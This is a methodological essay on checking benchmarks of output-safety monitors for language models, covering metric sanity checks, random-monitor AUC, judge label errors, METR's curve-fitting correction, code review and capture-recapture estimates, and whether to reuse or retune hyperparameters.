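Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three threshold-dependent metrics that Xie and colleagues use. They had in mind monitors for the image recognition in cars and drones. Their definitions start from two scores for each input, called returns. The safety return says how safe the outcome is, and the mission return says how well the system does its job. The metrics compare average returns:

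- Safety gain (SG) is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the safety return of a perfect model minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability cost (AC) is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

In the simplest case, the safety return is 0 for an unsafe output that the monitor misses and 1 for everything else. Safety gain is then the share of all outputs that are unsafe and flagged (0.15 for the example monitor), and residual hazard is the share that are unsafe and missed (0.05). If the mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise, availability cost is the share of all outputs that are false alarms (0.08). Recall is safety gain divided by the share of outputs that are unsafe, or 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

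When we add safety gain and residual hazard, the return with the monitor cancels:

SG + RH = (safety return of a perfect model) − (safety return without the monitor)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the monitor. In the simplest case it is the share of unsafe outputs, so every monitor tested on the same outputs must have the same sum.

In Guerin and colleagues' image-classification experiment, when the task is to detect the classifier's errors, one monitor has a safety gain of 0.184 and a residual hazard of 0.140. The other has a safety gain of 0.074 and a residual hazard of 0.251. The sums, 0.324 and 0.325, agree within rounding. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers monitors for camera-guided landing, calls this sum "global hazard". It is 0.202 in that paper's first experiment and higher under every type and severity of image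 corruption, as it should be if the corruption makes the model err more often.

The sum can also be a sign of an unexpected denominator. In Guerin and colleagues' drone example, under a rule that scores each candidate landing zone separately, safety gain is 0.805 and residual hazard is 0.195, which add up to exactly 1. Taken literally, this means that every candidate zone was unsafe. It seems more likely that the figures are shares of the unsafe zones only, which would make them recall and the miss rate. The 0.805 would then measure a different quantity from the 0.184 in the classification experiment, so the two would not be directly comparable.

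### A row that repeats another dataset

A reader can apply this check to the benchmark of eight monitors using only its printed tables. Under the definitions that Xie and colleagues adopted, the sum should be constant for each combination of model and dataset. With CodeLLaMA on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the sum is 0.64 or 0.65 for all eight monitors. Rounding explains the difference, because rounding the two numbers can shift their sum by up to 0.01. The agreement is good evidence that all eight monitors were scored on the same programs with the same labels, with about 64% or 65% of the programs labeled unsafe.

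A later table compares single monitors with combinations of monitors. In that table, the row for the quantitative method on MBPP has a sum of 0.54, and its figures are the same as those for HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

| Quantitative method with CodeLLaMA | SG + RH | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, main results | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| MBPP, main results | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 |
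| MBPP, comparison with combined monitors | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong row while assembling the later table. The error matters because readers use that row to judge whether combining monitors helps. Bagging, one way of combining them, has an availability cost of 0.21 on MBPP. That appears to be about a third lower than the quantitative method's availability cost, which the later table gives as 0.31. But the main results give it as 0.16, so bagging increased the cost by about a third.

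This is one row, and the authors' broader view that combining monitors is promising does not depend on it alone. The method and metric code could both be correct, and then a reviewer who read only the code would miss the problem. A script that writes both tables from one results file would prevent this kind of error. An August 2025 record in dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists only the 2024 preprint by Xie and colleagues, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

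Readers can also use the sum to calculate recall. On MBPP, the quantitative method has a safety gain of 0.23, so its recall is about 0.23/0.645, or 0.36, which means it missed almost two thirds of the programs that failed their tests.

Checking the sum will miss some errors. If the code calculates residual hazard by subtracting safety gain from the share of unsafe outputs, the sum will be right even when both metrics are wrong. A sum that varies between monitors also does not necessarily mean there is a coding error, because the team may have generated new outputs for each monitor and so tested each one on a slightly different set.

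### The AUC of a random monitor

A monitor that raises alerts at random should have an AUC close to 0.5. On NQ-OPEN, a question-answering dataset, the Random monitor has AUCs of 0.50, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.58 on the four models tested.

How close to 0.5 a guessing monitor's AUC should be depends on the number of outputs. With m unsafe and n safe outputs, and no ties, the standard error of its AUC is the square root of (m + n + 1)/(12mn). Xie and colleagues give the size of NQ-OPEN as 3,610 prompts in one place and 3,605 in another, a difference too small to matter here. If half of the outputs were unsafe, the standard error would be just under 0.01, so 0.56 and 0.44 would be about six standard errors from 0.5, and 0.58 about eight.

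Random variation can't plausibly explain deviations of that size on the full dataset, but such deviations would be ordinary on a small sample. The root-mean-square distance of the four values from 0.5 is 0.058, about what would be expected from 100 outputs. Four values are too few to determine the sample size well, and they are compatible with anything from about a dozen to almost 300 outputs. Xie and colleagues may have computed AUC on a subset of about 100 examples, the number they used for the GPT models, but there are other possible explanations, such as a random generator that gave many outputs the same score.

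If the other AUCs also come from about 100 outputs, the 0.03 gap between average entropy and SelfCheckGPT on TruthfulQA with Vicuna is almost no evidence of a real difference. The box-based monitor's low AUCs on TruthfulQA would also be less certain, because the previous section's estimate assumed that all 817 answers were used. With 100 answers, LLaMA's 0.40 would be less than two standard errors below 0.5, while Alpaca's 0.30 would still be more than three below.

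The Random monitor needs no language model, so a team can run it a thousand times on the saved labels with very little compute. The average AUC should be 0.50, and the spread shows how much scores in the same table can vary by chance alone. If the average is not 0.50, there is a bug in the metric or in the random generator.

### Two versions of availability cost

Xie and colleagues' equation sets the mission return at −2 for a false alarm and +0.2 in every other case, rather than using 0 and 1. A monitor therefore earns 0.2 even when it misses an unsafe output. But the explanation below the equation gives the 0.2 for a correct report. If a "report" means an alert, a monitor that stays silent earns nothing under that explanation.

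The Random monitor can help show which version the code follows. Suppose it works like a coin flip, alerting on half of the outputs and staying silent on the other half. Each time it stays silent, it earns 0.2 under the equation and nothing under the explanation. Both costs are measured against the same return for the unmonitored model, so they differ by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. On NQ-OPEN with LLaMA, the cost should be about 0.63 under the equation and 0.725 under the explanation. The table reports 0.72, which is closer to the second figure.

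This suggests that the code follows the explanation and that the equation is misprinted. By the working rule, we can't say whether the code has an implementation error until we know whether the explanation or the equation is the specification. The strength of the evidence depends on the sample size. With all 3,610 outputs, chance would move the cost by less than 0.02, which would rule out the equation. With 100 outputs, chance could easily move it by 0.08, and the match would be weak evidence. One match could be luck in any case, but we can repeat the calculation for the other three models, and a version that fitted all four would leave much less doubt.

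Mismatches like this are easy to make. Guerin and colleagues describe the sum discussed above as one of availability cost and residual hazard, but their equation correctly adds safety gain and residual hazard. This mismatch is harmless because the derivation makes clear which one they meant. But both versions of availability cost are possible, and they can rank monitors differently.

Suppose monitor B raises one more false alarm and 15 more correct alerts per 100 outputs than monitor A. Under the equation, B's cost is higher by 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.022. Under the explanation, the false alarm adds 0.02 and the correct alerts subtract 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so B's cost is lower by 0.01. In the second version, a correct alert also counts in a monitor's favor twice, once in safety gain and again in availability cost. This design is questionable for a metric meant to measure disruption, but a team could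 defend it if the paper states it clearly.

The weights also change the scale, so a cost of 0.72 does not mean that the monitor wrongly blocked 72% of outputs, and it isn't comparable with the 0.304 that Guerin and colleagues report for one of their image monitors. Even within one experiment, "availability cost" can refer to very different quantities. Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection monitor that makes a simulated car brake. Its availability cost was 0.065 when they counted false alarms frame by frame, and 0.80 when they counted the driving time lost because an emergency stop ended the trip. Both calculations follow their stated rules, but only the second reflects how little the car drove.

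### When the judge supplies the labels

All of these metrics assume that outputs have been correctly labeled as safe or unsafe. In large benchmarks, an automated judge (a model or program) often labels each output, and its errors carry over into the metrics.

In the benchmark's pilot study, GPT-judge, the version of GPT-3 that supplies the benchmark's truth labels, recognised only 64% of the false TruthfulQA answers from partial text, while people recognised about 88%. People found evidence in the partial answers that the judge missed, so the study's estimate of how early a monitor could intervene depends on whether people or the judge read the answers. The gap does not show that the benchmark's labels are wrong, because they describe whole answers.

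We can estimate how judge errors change a score. Suppose a judge correctly labels 16 of the 20 unsafe outputs in the example but also labels 8 of the 80 safe ones as unsafe, so 8 of its 24 "unsafe" labels are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's scores, the distance between the AUC and 0.5 is multiplied by the share of truly unsafe outputs among those labelled unsafe (16/24) minus the share among those labelled safe (4/76), which is 0.61. The monitor's measured AUC therefore falls from 0.87 to 0.73.

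None of the checks on the results table would reveal this. Safety gain and residual hazard would add up to 0.24 instead of 0.20, but they would do so for every monitor, and a random monitor would still have an AUC of about 0.5.

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to all the monitors' scores, every AUC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, although smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when a judge and a monitor make the same mistakes. For example, if a judge tends to label long answers as unsafe, the box-based monitor would gain AUC by sharing that bias, because it also gives long answers higher scores if its token count is not divided by length. A monitor that asks a language model whether an answer is acceptable has a similar advantage if the judge is a language model that misses the same problems.

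The team can check the judge directly by having people label a random sample of complete outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts or the monitors' scores. The sample should include outputs from every model, because a judge that works well on one model's style may do badly on another's. The team can then report how often the judge misses unsafe outputs and how often it labels safe ones unsafe. When unsafe outputs are rare, the overall agreement rate can be high even if the judge misses many of them. In the example, a judge that called everything safe would match the human labels 80% of the time.

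A language model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same text, either because it samples its answers or, if it is hosted, because the provider may update it between benchmark runs. The team can measure the variation from sampling by running the judge twice on the same saved outputs. To detect the effect of updates, it needs to save the verdicts along with the judge's version and the date, so that it can rescore old outputs later and check whether the verdicts have changed.

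### METR's correction

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, corrected its widely cited 50% time horizon metric in March 2026. The metric is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

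Each model attempts about 230 tasks, usually eight times each. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR said it chose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. But its code maximized ten times the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of those outcomes, with some weighting of tasks) minus β². The β² term penalizes steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow.

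A shallower curve raises the 50% horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose the only informative tasks take one hour and a strong model completes 80% of them. Reducing the slope from 0.6 to 0.55 raises its horizon from 10.1 to 12.4 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of the same tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.0 to 4.8 minutes. METR found that the penalty tended to have this effect in its own results, which would have made progress from weak to strong models look somewhat faster than it was.

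METR calls the penalty a mistake, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the fix as "a modelling error correction". The penalty is also an error under the working rule, because it was in the code but not in the stated procedure. If METR had announced it in advance, it would have been a modelling choice, since statisticians often penalize steep curves to keep a model from fitting noise, but a doubtful one. METR says there was little reason to pull slopes towards zero, though pulling them towards their average might make sense. In its tests on held-out tasks, curves with the same slope for all models predicted best.

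METR does not say how it found the mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so an outsider could have noticed the extra term. A known-answer test could also have exposed it. A tester would simulate many sets of successes and failures for an invented model with a ten-hour horizon and a known slope, then check whether the fitted horizons centre on ten hours. The tester could also weaken the penalty and see whether the result changes. METR's repair similarly weakens the penalty. The term is still in the code, but the multiplier on the log-likelihood is now 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

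The error changed the results less than some legitimate choices do. METR reports that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of these alternatives give estimates within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in either direction.

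A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR got this result with the standard curve, so correcting the code does not remove the problem. A different curve might, and METR tried several that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

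## What reviewers of the code can and cannot find

Xie and colleagues say in a single clause that two people verified their code, which leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the check. The two people may have read every line, or only run the code and looked at the output. They may have worked separately, worked together, or split the code so that each line had one reader. They may even have written the code themselves. Xie and colleagues also do not mention any errors the two people found, which would have been the best evidence that the check could find errors.

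### How well people find errors by reading

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with testing it. Their 74 participants were 42 students and 32 professional programmers, who worked for NASA or a contractor and had ten years' experience on average. The four small programs in the study contained 34 known errors, some made by the original programmers and some planted. Each participant worked on three of the programs, using a different technique on each.

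In code reading, participants worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, ran the program and looked for wrong outputs. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would together execute every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards.

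Among the professionals, readers found a larger share of each program's errors than testers did, by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1), even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their own work and the programs had no comments. If the testers had found half of the errors, the readers would still have missed about a third.

The students' results were less favourable to reading. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing. In the other group, the three did not differ significantly. Later experiments have not settled the question, and in some of them testing found more errors than reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, point out that most empirical studies of such techniques do not consider the people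 who apply them. Basili and Selby's results suggest that this omission is serious, because the same technique did much better when some people applied it than when others did.

Code readers and functional testers also found different kinds of error. Readers found more interface errors, where one part of a program relies on a false assumption about another. A reversed monitor score is often an interface error. The monitor's code may give safer outputs higher scores while the AUC code is written for the opposite order, and each piece looks correct by itself. Functional testers found more control errors, where the program takes the wrong branch for some input, so a benchmark team has good reason to use both techniques.

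A test can also expose an error that the tester then overlooks. Basili and Selby counted the errors that a participant's test runs made visible separately from the errors that the participant reported. Likewise, anyone who reads a results table can see an AUC of 0.58 for a monitor that guesses, but somebody still has to recognise that it needs an explanation.

All 34 errors were in the source code. The experiment did not cover errors in the requirements or the specification, so it does not show how often a reader would notice that a correctly programmed metric measures the wrong thing.

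### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Suppose each of two reviewers finds half of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If some errors are hard for everybody, the misses are correlated and more errors escape. When each reviewer misses a share q of the errors and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

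With q = 0.5 and r = 0.5, 37.5% of the errors remain (0.25 + 0.125). If r is 1 instead, the second reviewer finds nothing new and half of the errors remain.

The best-known evidence that people's mistakes coincide comes from programmers, not reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output, so that the other teams outvote one team's mistake. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and judged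 the outputs against a 28th version that had already been through several million.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed together. If every version failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is a higher rate than any of them had, at least eight would fail together on about two inputs in ten billion, so a million tests would be very unlikely to contain even one such input. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion that Ganssle quotes in his blog on embedded systems.

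The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem, such as boundary cases, are harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about what they had found difficult. People who review code probably make the same mistakes as each other too. For example, two reviewers who both learned AUC from a textbook that ignores ties may both accept code that handles ties wrongly.

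Suppose a benchmark's code has 40 errors, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Reviewers work separately, and each finds 85% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones. The table gives the expected numbers.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by reviewer A | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Found by reviewer B | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Found by both | 14.45 | 0.45 | 14.9 |
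| Found by neither | 0.45 | 14.45 | 14.9 |

Each reviewer finds half of the errors, but together they miss about 37%, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.5. Almost all the errors they both miss are hard to find. A third reviewer with the same abilities would reduce the share missed to 31%, whereas three reviewers with independent misses would leave 12.5%. Adding someone who finds different things difficult, such as a statistician to read the metrics or a person who has used the original method, would probably help more.

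### Estimating how many errors are left

If two reviewers separately list the errors they find, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. This technique is called capture–recapture, after a method biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 9, and 6 are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 9 errors, or two thirds. If A also found two thirds of all the errors, then the 12 that A found are two thirds of the total, which must be 18. The general formula is

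estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18

Together the reviewers found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors, so the estimate is that 3 remain.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Both reviewers must read the whole code in the same version, because an error that A fixes before B starts can't appear on both lists. They must not share their findings. Someone has to remove false reports from the lists first, then decide correctly when two descriptions refer to the same error. B must also be as likely to find an error that A found as one that A missed.

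The last assumption is the least plausible, because some errors are harder to see than others. Reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the example with 40 errors, the overlap of 14.9 consists almost entirely of easy errors. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 14.9, or about 26.8 errors in total. The reviewers have found 25.1 different errors, so they would conclude that fewer than two remain, when there are about 15.

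If the two reviewers each concentrate on a different part of the code, the overlap becomes too small and the estimate too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. A team that splits the code between its reviewers therefore can't use the technique, even though someone has read every line.

Small counts make the estimate very uncertain. A common correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 17.6 errors for the lists of 12 and 9, with a standard error of about 2.4. The number remaining could plausibly be from zero to seven. The estimate is still useful as a warning. If two reviewers each find ten errors and only one is on both lists, many more probably remain, and the team should keep reading before it runs the benchmark.

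### Who can check the code

Zeng and colleagues had co-authors review the code. Co-authors are the easiest reviewers to recruit and know what the code is supposed to do, but they have usually discussed the design together. If they share a wrong idea of how a metric works, the reviewer will approve code that contains the same mistake.

A method's original authors are more likely to notice such a mistake in their own method. The inventors of SelfCheckGPT would probably have noticed that a question about toxicity no longer compared the model's answer with anything. Original authors also know about steps missing from their paper, like the rounding step that Sabre's developers left out. But they have an interest in the result, and will look harder for a bug that lowers their method's score than for one that raises it. A benchmark team can limit this bias by sending every method's code to its authors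 with the same deadline, and by publishing their replies and any resulting changes.

Some conferences also appoint artifact evaluators, usually volunteers, who install the code submitted with a paper and try to reproduce its main results. They can find missing files, undocumented steps and numbers that do not match the paper. They are less likely to find an error that affected the original experiments, because running the same code on the same data gives the same wrong number. An evaluator who ran METR's original code would have reproduced the published time horizons, which included the effect of the unwanted penalty.

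After publication, anyone can check the code if the team has released it. Zeng and colleagues also released all their generated results. Such outputs are very useful for a benchmark of monitors because readers can use the saved scores and labels to recompute every AUC in seconds, without running a language model.

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) provides some evidence on how often outsiders report problems. It collects cases in which a paper describes one method and its code implements another. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 issues (public messages that report problems or ask questions) in 1,890 public code repositories linked to papers. After filtering with a language model and then by hand, they had 59 mismatches, or about 3 per 100 repositories. They also found 65 mismatches in 171 reports by researchers who had deliberately tried to reproduce a paper, or about 38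 per 100 reports.

The comparison is rough, because the repositories and the reproduced papers were different and the language model may have discarded genuine cases. But the gap is large, and the obvious explanation is that most people who download code want to use it and have no reason to compare it with the paper line by line. A lack of reported problems is therefore poor evidence that the code is right.

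### Code that runs

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how usable the released code of safety benchmarks is. It covered 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024: 12 on jailbreaks, 13 on hallucination and 6 on prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in the text that a model reads. These benchmarks mostly test models and attacks rather than monitors, but their code has to do many of the same things as code for benchmarking monitors.

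Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run each repository's example scripts. They followed the repository's instructions and gave up if the scripts still did not run after four hours of setup and debugging. When their outcomes differed, Chu and colleagues recorded the better one. The exercise took more than 220 hours of work. The percentages Chu and colleagues report correspond to the following counts.

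| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No code to run | 7 |

Chu and colleagues describe the first row as 39% of repositories, but the 12 benchmarks in it are 39% of all 31, including the 7 that had released no code or only data. Half of the 24 with code ran without changes. That is still low for code meant to let others repeat an evaluation, especially as the researchers counted the better of two attempts. The most common obstacles were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Only 16% of the benchmarks had flawless installation instructions, and only 6% had ethical guidance in the repository, although some repositories contained harmful text produced by successful jailbreaks. The share of benchmarks with runnable code did not improve significantly over the period.

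They then looked at whether better code attracts more users, measuring adoption mainly by citations per day. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations than those with no accessible code (p = 0.005), but benchmarks whose code needed changes did not. Because the significant comparison was with papers that had no accessible code, and only three repositories failed to run, this does not show that researchers prefer working code to broken code. Well-known authors may also be more likely both to publish working code and to be cited.

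Adoption did not correlate significantly with code quality, as scored by programs such as Pylint, which scans source code for likely mistakes and poor style without running it. The citation record of a benchmark's most prominent author correlated strongly with adoption (0.71 between that author's h-index and citations per day) but not significantly with code quality. A benchmark's popularity is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked its code.

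Neither running the code nor scanning it with Pylint tests whether the results are correct. A missing library stops the program, so the user has to fix it before getting any result. With a reversed sign in the AUC code, the program still runs and returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks like any other AUC. Pylint can flag an undefined variable, but it cannot determine which direction a monitor's score is supposed to have. Errors that remain at publication are therefore likely to be ones that do not stop the program.

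Users who repair broken code can also introduce new differences. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 public repositories use OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0.0 replaced the old commands for calling a model. Four repositories used the old commands without stating which version they needed, so a new user would install the latest version and the code would fail. Two others mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work.

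The two researchers repaired these failures differently. One rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other added code that translated the old commands into new ones, or modified the library itself. Both versions ran, and two papers based on different versions would both report using the same benchmark.

Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs changed any scores, but such repairs could. Suppose the provider's server rejects some requests. One user's repaired code stops with an error message, while another's records an empty answer and continues. A judge will probably label the empty answers as safe, so the second user will report a safer model. A benchmark team can prevent most such differences by listing the exact version of every library, or by distributing the code in a container, which packages the libraries with the program. Only one of the repositories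 offered a container.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a paper and its code in minutes, so a team can easily add one to a review. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested how many mismatches between paper and code 22 models could find. They kept 92 real mismatches from the public messages and reproduction reports after further checks, and had GPT-5 create 543 artificial ones by altering the code of other projects. Each model received a paper with its code and had to list the mismatches.

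The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%), though newer models may find more. GPT-5 Mini did well partly because it listed more suspected mismatches per paper than the full GPT-5, which gave it more chances to include a real one. Models did worse when the paper and code were long, and most did worst on the most recent papers, perhaps because they had seen older papers and code in training. A new benchmark with a large code base would be difficult for both reasons.

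To measure false reports, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked the output of three models on 20 papers. They added the genuine mismatches the models found to those already known, for a total of 129.

| Model | Genuine reports | False reports | Share of the 129 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 56% |

Between 5% and 30% of the reports were false. Some came from ambiguous wording in the paper, some from wrong assumptions about what a library function does, and one from a formula that lost a term when software converted the paper to text. A person can dismiss such reports fairly quickly. The missed mismatches are a bigger problem, and the last column probably understates them, because the 129 exclude any mismatch that no person had reported and none of the three models found. The same bias makes capture–recapture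 estimates too low.

The models had most trouble with steps that are in the code but not in the paper. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an omitted step, it has to decide which of the code's many undescribed details matter. METR's penalty on steep curves was an undescribed step.

The 46.7% covers only some kinds of implementation error. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded plain bugs, such as a crash on empty input, and default settings that differ from the paper if the user can set the right values. According to Baumgärtner and Gurevych's summary, studies of papers without their code have had similar results. Bianchi and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds inconsistencies in the text of AI papers, such as wrong calculations in tables. It was fairly precise but missed many errors. Xi and colleagues (2025) and Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered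 papers so that their main claims no longer held, and found that language models struggled to detect most of the alterations.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also gave the models the code without the paper. The share of real mismatches they found fell by about half on average, and descriptions in the repository or the models' memory of the paper probably accounted for some of those they still found. A reviewer without a specification can still notice code that looks odd, but has much less to compare it with.

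### A review protocol

Before anyone reviews the code, the team should write a specification that gives every formula and prompt, the direction of every score, the treatment of ties and missing answers, and the order of averaging. The team then freezes one version of the code and lists the exact version of each library. If the specification can be read two ways, as with the two versions of availability cost in the running example, the team should choose one before the review starts.

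Next, someone who will not take part in the review plants errors in a separate copy of the code; ten is a practical number for a small benchmark. The share that reviewers find is a useful estimate of the share of real errors they would find only if the planted errors resemble real ones. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial mismatches in SciCoQA, while no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it had created the artificial mismatches. Still, the models' results on artificial and real mismatches had a correlation of 0.94, so planted errors may be better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how much they miss. The best errors to plant are copies of ones people have made in published code, such as a reversed score, a penalty missing from the specification, or clean images added to a method that should train only on adversarial ones.

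Two people who did not write the code then read the whole copy separately. They should work out what each function computes before comparing it with the specification, because someone who reads the specification line first may see what they expect to see. The readers in Basili and Selby's experiment worked in this order. Each person lists the location of every suspected error and the time spent. They should finish their lists before seeing each other's or a language model's, since otherwise the overlap can't be used to estimate how many errors remain. A language model can review the code afterwards, and one of the two readers can check its reports. The team also runs known-answer tests on the methods, which can catch errors that both readers overlooked.

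Next, another programmer writes the metrics again from the specification, without seeing the first version. The team runs both versions on the same saved scores and labels and investigates every disagreement. Given Knight and Leveson's results, the team should not treat agreement as proof that the metrics are correct. But the comparison can find errors as long as the versions sometimes fail differently, even if their failures are not independent. Among the 27 programs, many failures were not shared by all the others. The team should agree in advance on how close two numbers must be to count as matching, since an earlier experiment with the radar program produced apparent failures that were only rounding differences.

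Language models have made extra versions much cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming and that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. If a language model wrote the first version of a metric, it would be better for a person or a different model to write the second, because two versions from the same model may well contain the same misunderstanding.

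Finally, the team removes the planted errors, corrects the real ones, checks the finished results table and publishes a log. The log should record which version of the code the reviewers read, who they were and whether they had written any of it. It should also list every confirmed error with its effect on the results, whether the error moved one AUC by 0.001 or reversed the ranking.

For a benchmark like the one by Xie and colleagues, the summary of such a log could be three sentences long: "Two people who had not written the code read all of it separately. They found 15 errors, 6 of which both found, and 7 of the 10 planted errors. We corrected all 15 before the final run." A reader who also knew the length of each list could estimate the number of remaining errors in two ways. If the lists had 12 and 9 errors, capture–recapture would give an estimate of about 3. The planted errors would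 give an estimate of about 6, because finding 15 errors at a rate of 70% implies a total of about 21. Neither estimate would be precise. With only ten planted errors, for example, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Both estimates would probably be too low if the remaining errors were the hard ones to find.

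## Choosing hyperparameters: reuse earlier settings or tune again

Reviewing the code does not show whether the hyperparameter values suit the models in the benchmark. The option that takes the least effort is to use inherited settings, which are values copied from earlier work without new tuning. Xie and colleagues say they configured the eight monitors this way. The alternative is to tune by trying several settings for each method and keeping the best.

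### The case for reuse

Reusing earlier settings saves a lot of computing. Xie and colleagues used more than 500 GPU hours, and repeating everything with 20 settings per monitor could take 10,000. That estimate is too high for monitors, because a team can save the model's outputs once and score them again. The adapted SelfCheckGPT took about 1.4 seconds on TruthfulQA, apparently per answer, so trying another prompt on all 817 answers would take about 19 minutes. Changing the threshold doesn't require new scores. Saving computing is a much stronger reason to reuse settings in unlearning and alignment training, where every new learning rate requires another training run.

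Reusing published hyperparameters also limits the benchmark author's freedom to favour a method. Someone who tunes eight monitors by hand can give up early on one and persist with another, perhaps without noticing. A rule to use the published values prevents this, as long as there is only one set. If two earlier papers used different layers for the same monitor, the benchmark author still has to choose between them.

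Reusing hyperparameters keeps results comparable with those in earlier papers only if the model, data and task also stay the same. Xie and colleagues applied the methods to new models and partial outputs, and reworded SelfCheckGPT's question, so their scores would not have been comparable with the original papers' scores whatever settings they chose.

### The argument against reuse

The argument against inherited settings has three premises and a conclusion:

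1. A safety method is a family of configurations, one for each combination of hyperparameter values.
2. The best configuration depends on the model, the data and the task.
3. Settings chosen elsewhere fit some methods better than others.
4. Therefore, a benchmark with inherited settings ranks configurations, and the methods themselves might rank differently.

The fullest discussion of methods as families of configurations concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a benchmark of optimizers, suggests that Adam is several optimizers, depending on which hyperparameters the user tunes. Adam with four tunable hyperparameters can do more than Adam with only a tunable learning rate, but it is harder to tune.

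One reply is that a method includes prior knowledge of which hyperparameter values are reasonable. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) defines an optimizer this way. By the same reasoning, a monitor would include a recommended range of layers, and a benchmark that went outside this range would be testing a different method. This makes the family of methods smaller, but it still has more than one member unless the inventors recommend a single value for every model.

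Thresholds are the clearest case of settings that depend on the model. The quantitative monitor, for example, compares a threshold with the distance from an internal state to the nearest cluster centre. A network with twice as many numbers per state will produce distances about 1.41 times as large if each number differs from the centre by about the same amount in both networks. A threshold copied from the smaller network could then flag almost everything. Xie and colleagues accept that thresholds depend on the model, since their appendix mentions different thresholds for each pair of task and model.

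The team could copy a rule instead of a distance, such as "alert when the score is higher than 90% of the scores on safe outputs". The rule should transfer much better because it doesn't depend on the units of the score. This is a good solution for thresholds, but it doesn't help with the choice of layer or the number of clusters, and how much those matter on a new model would have to be tested.

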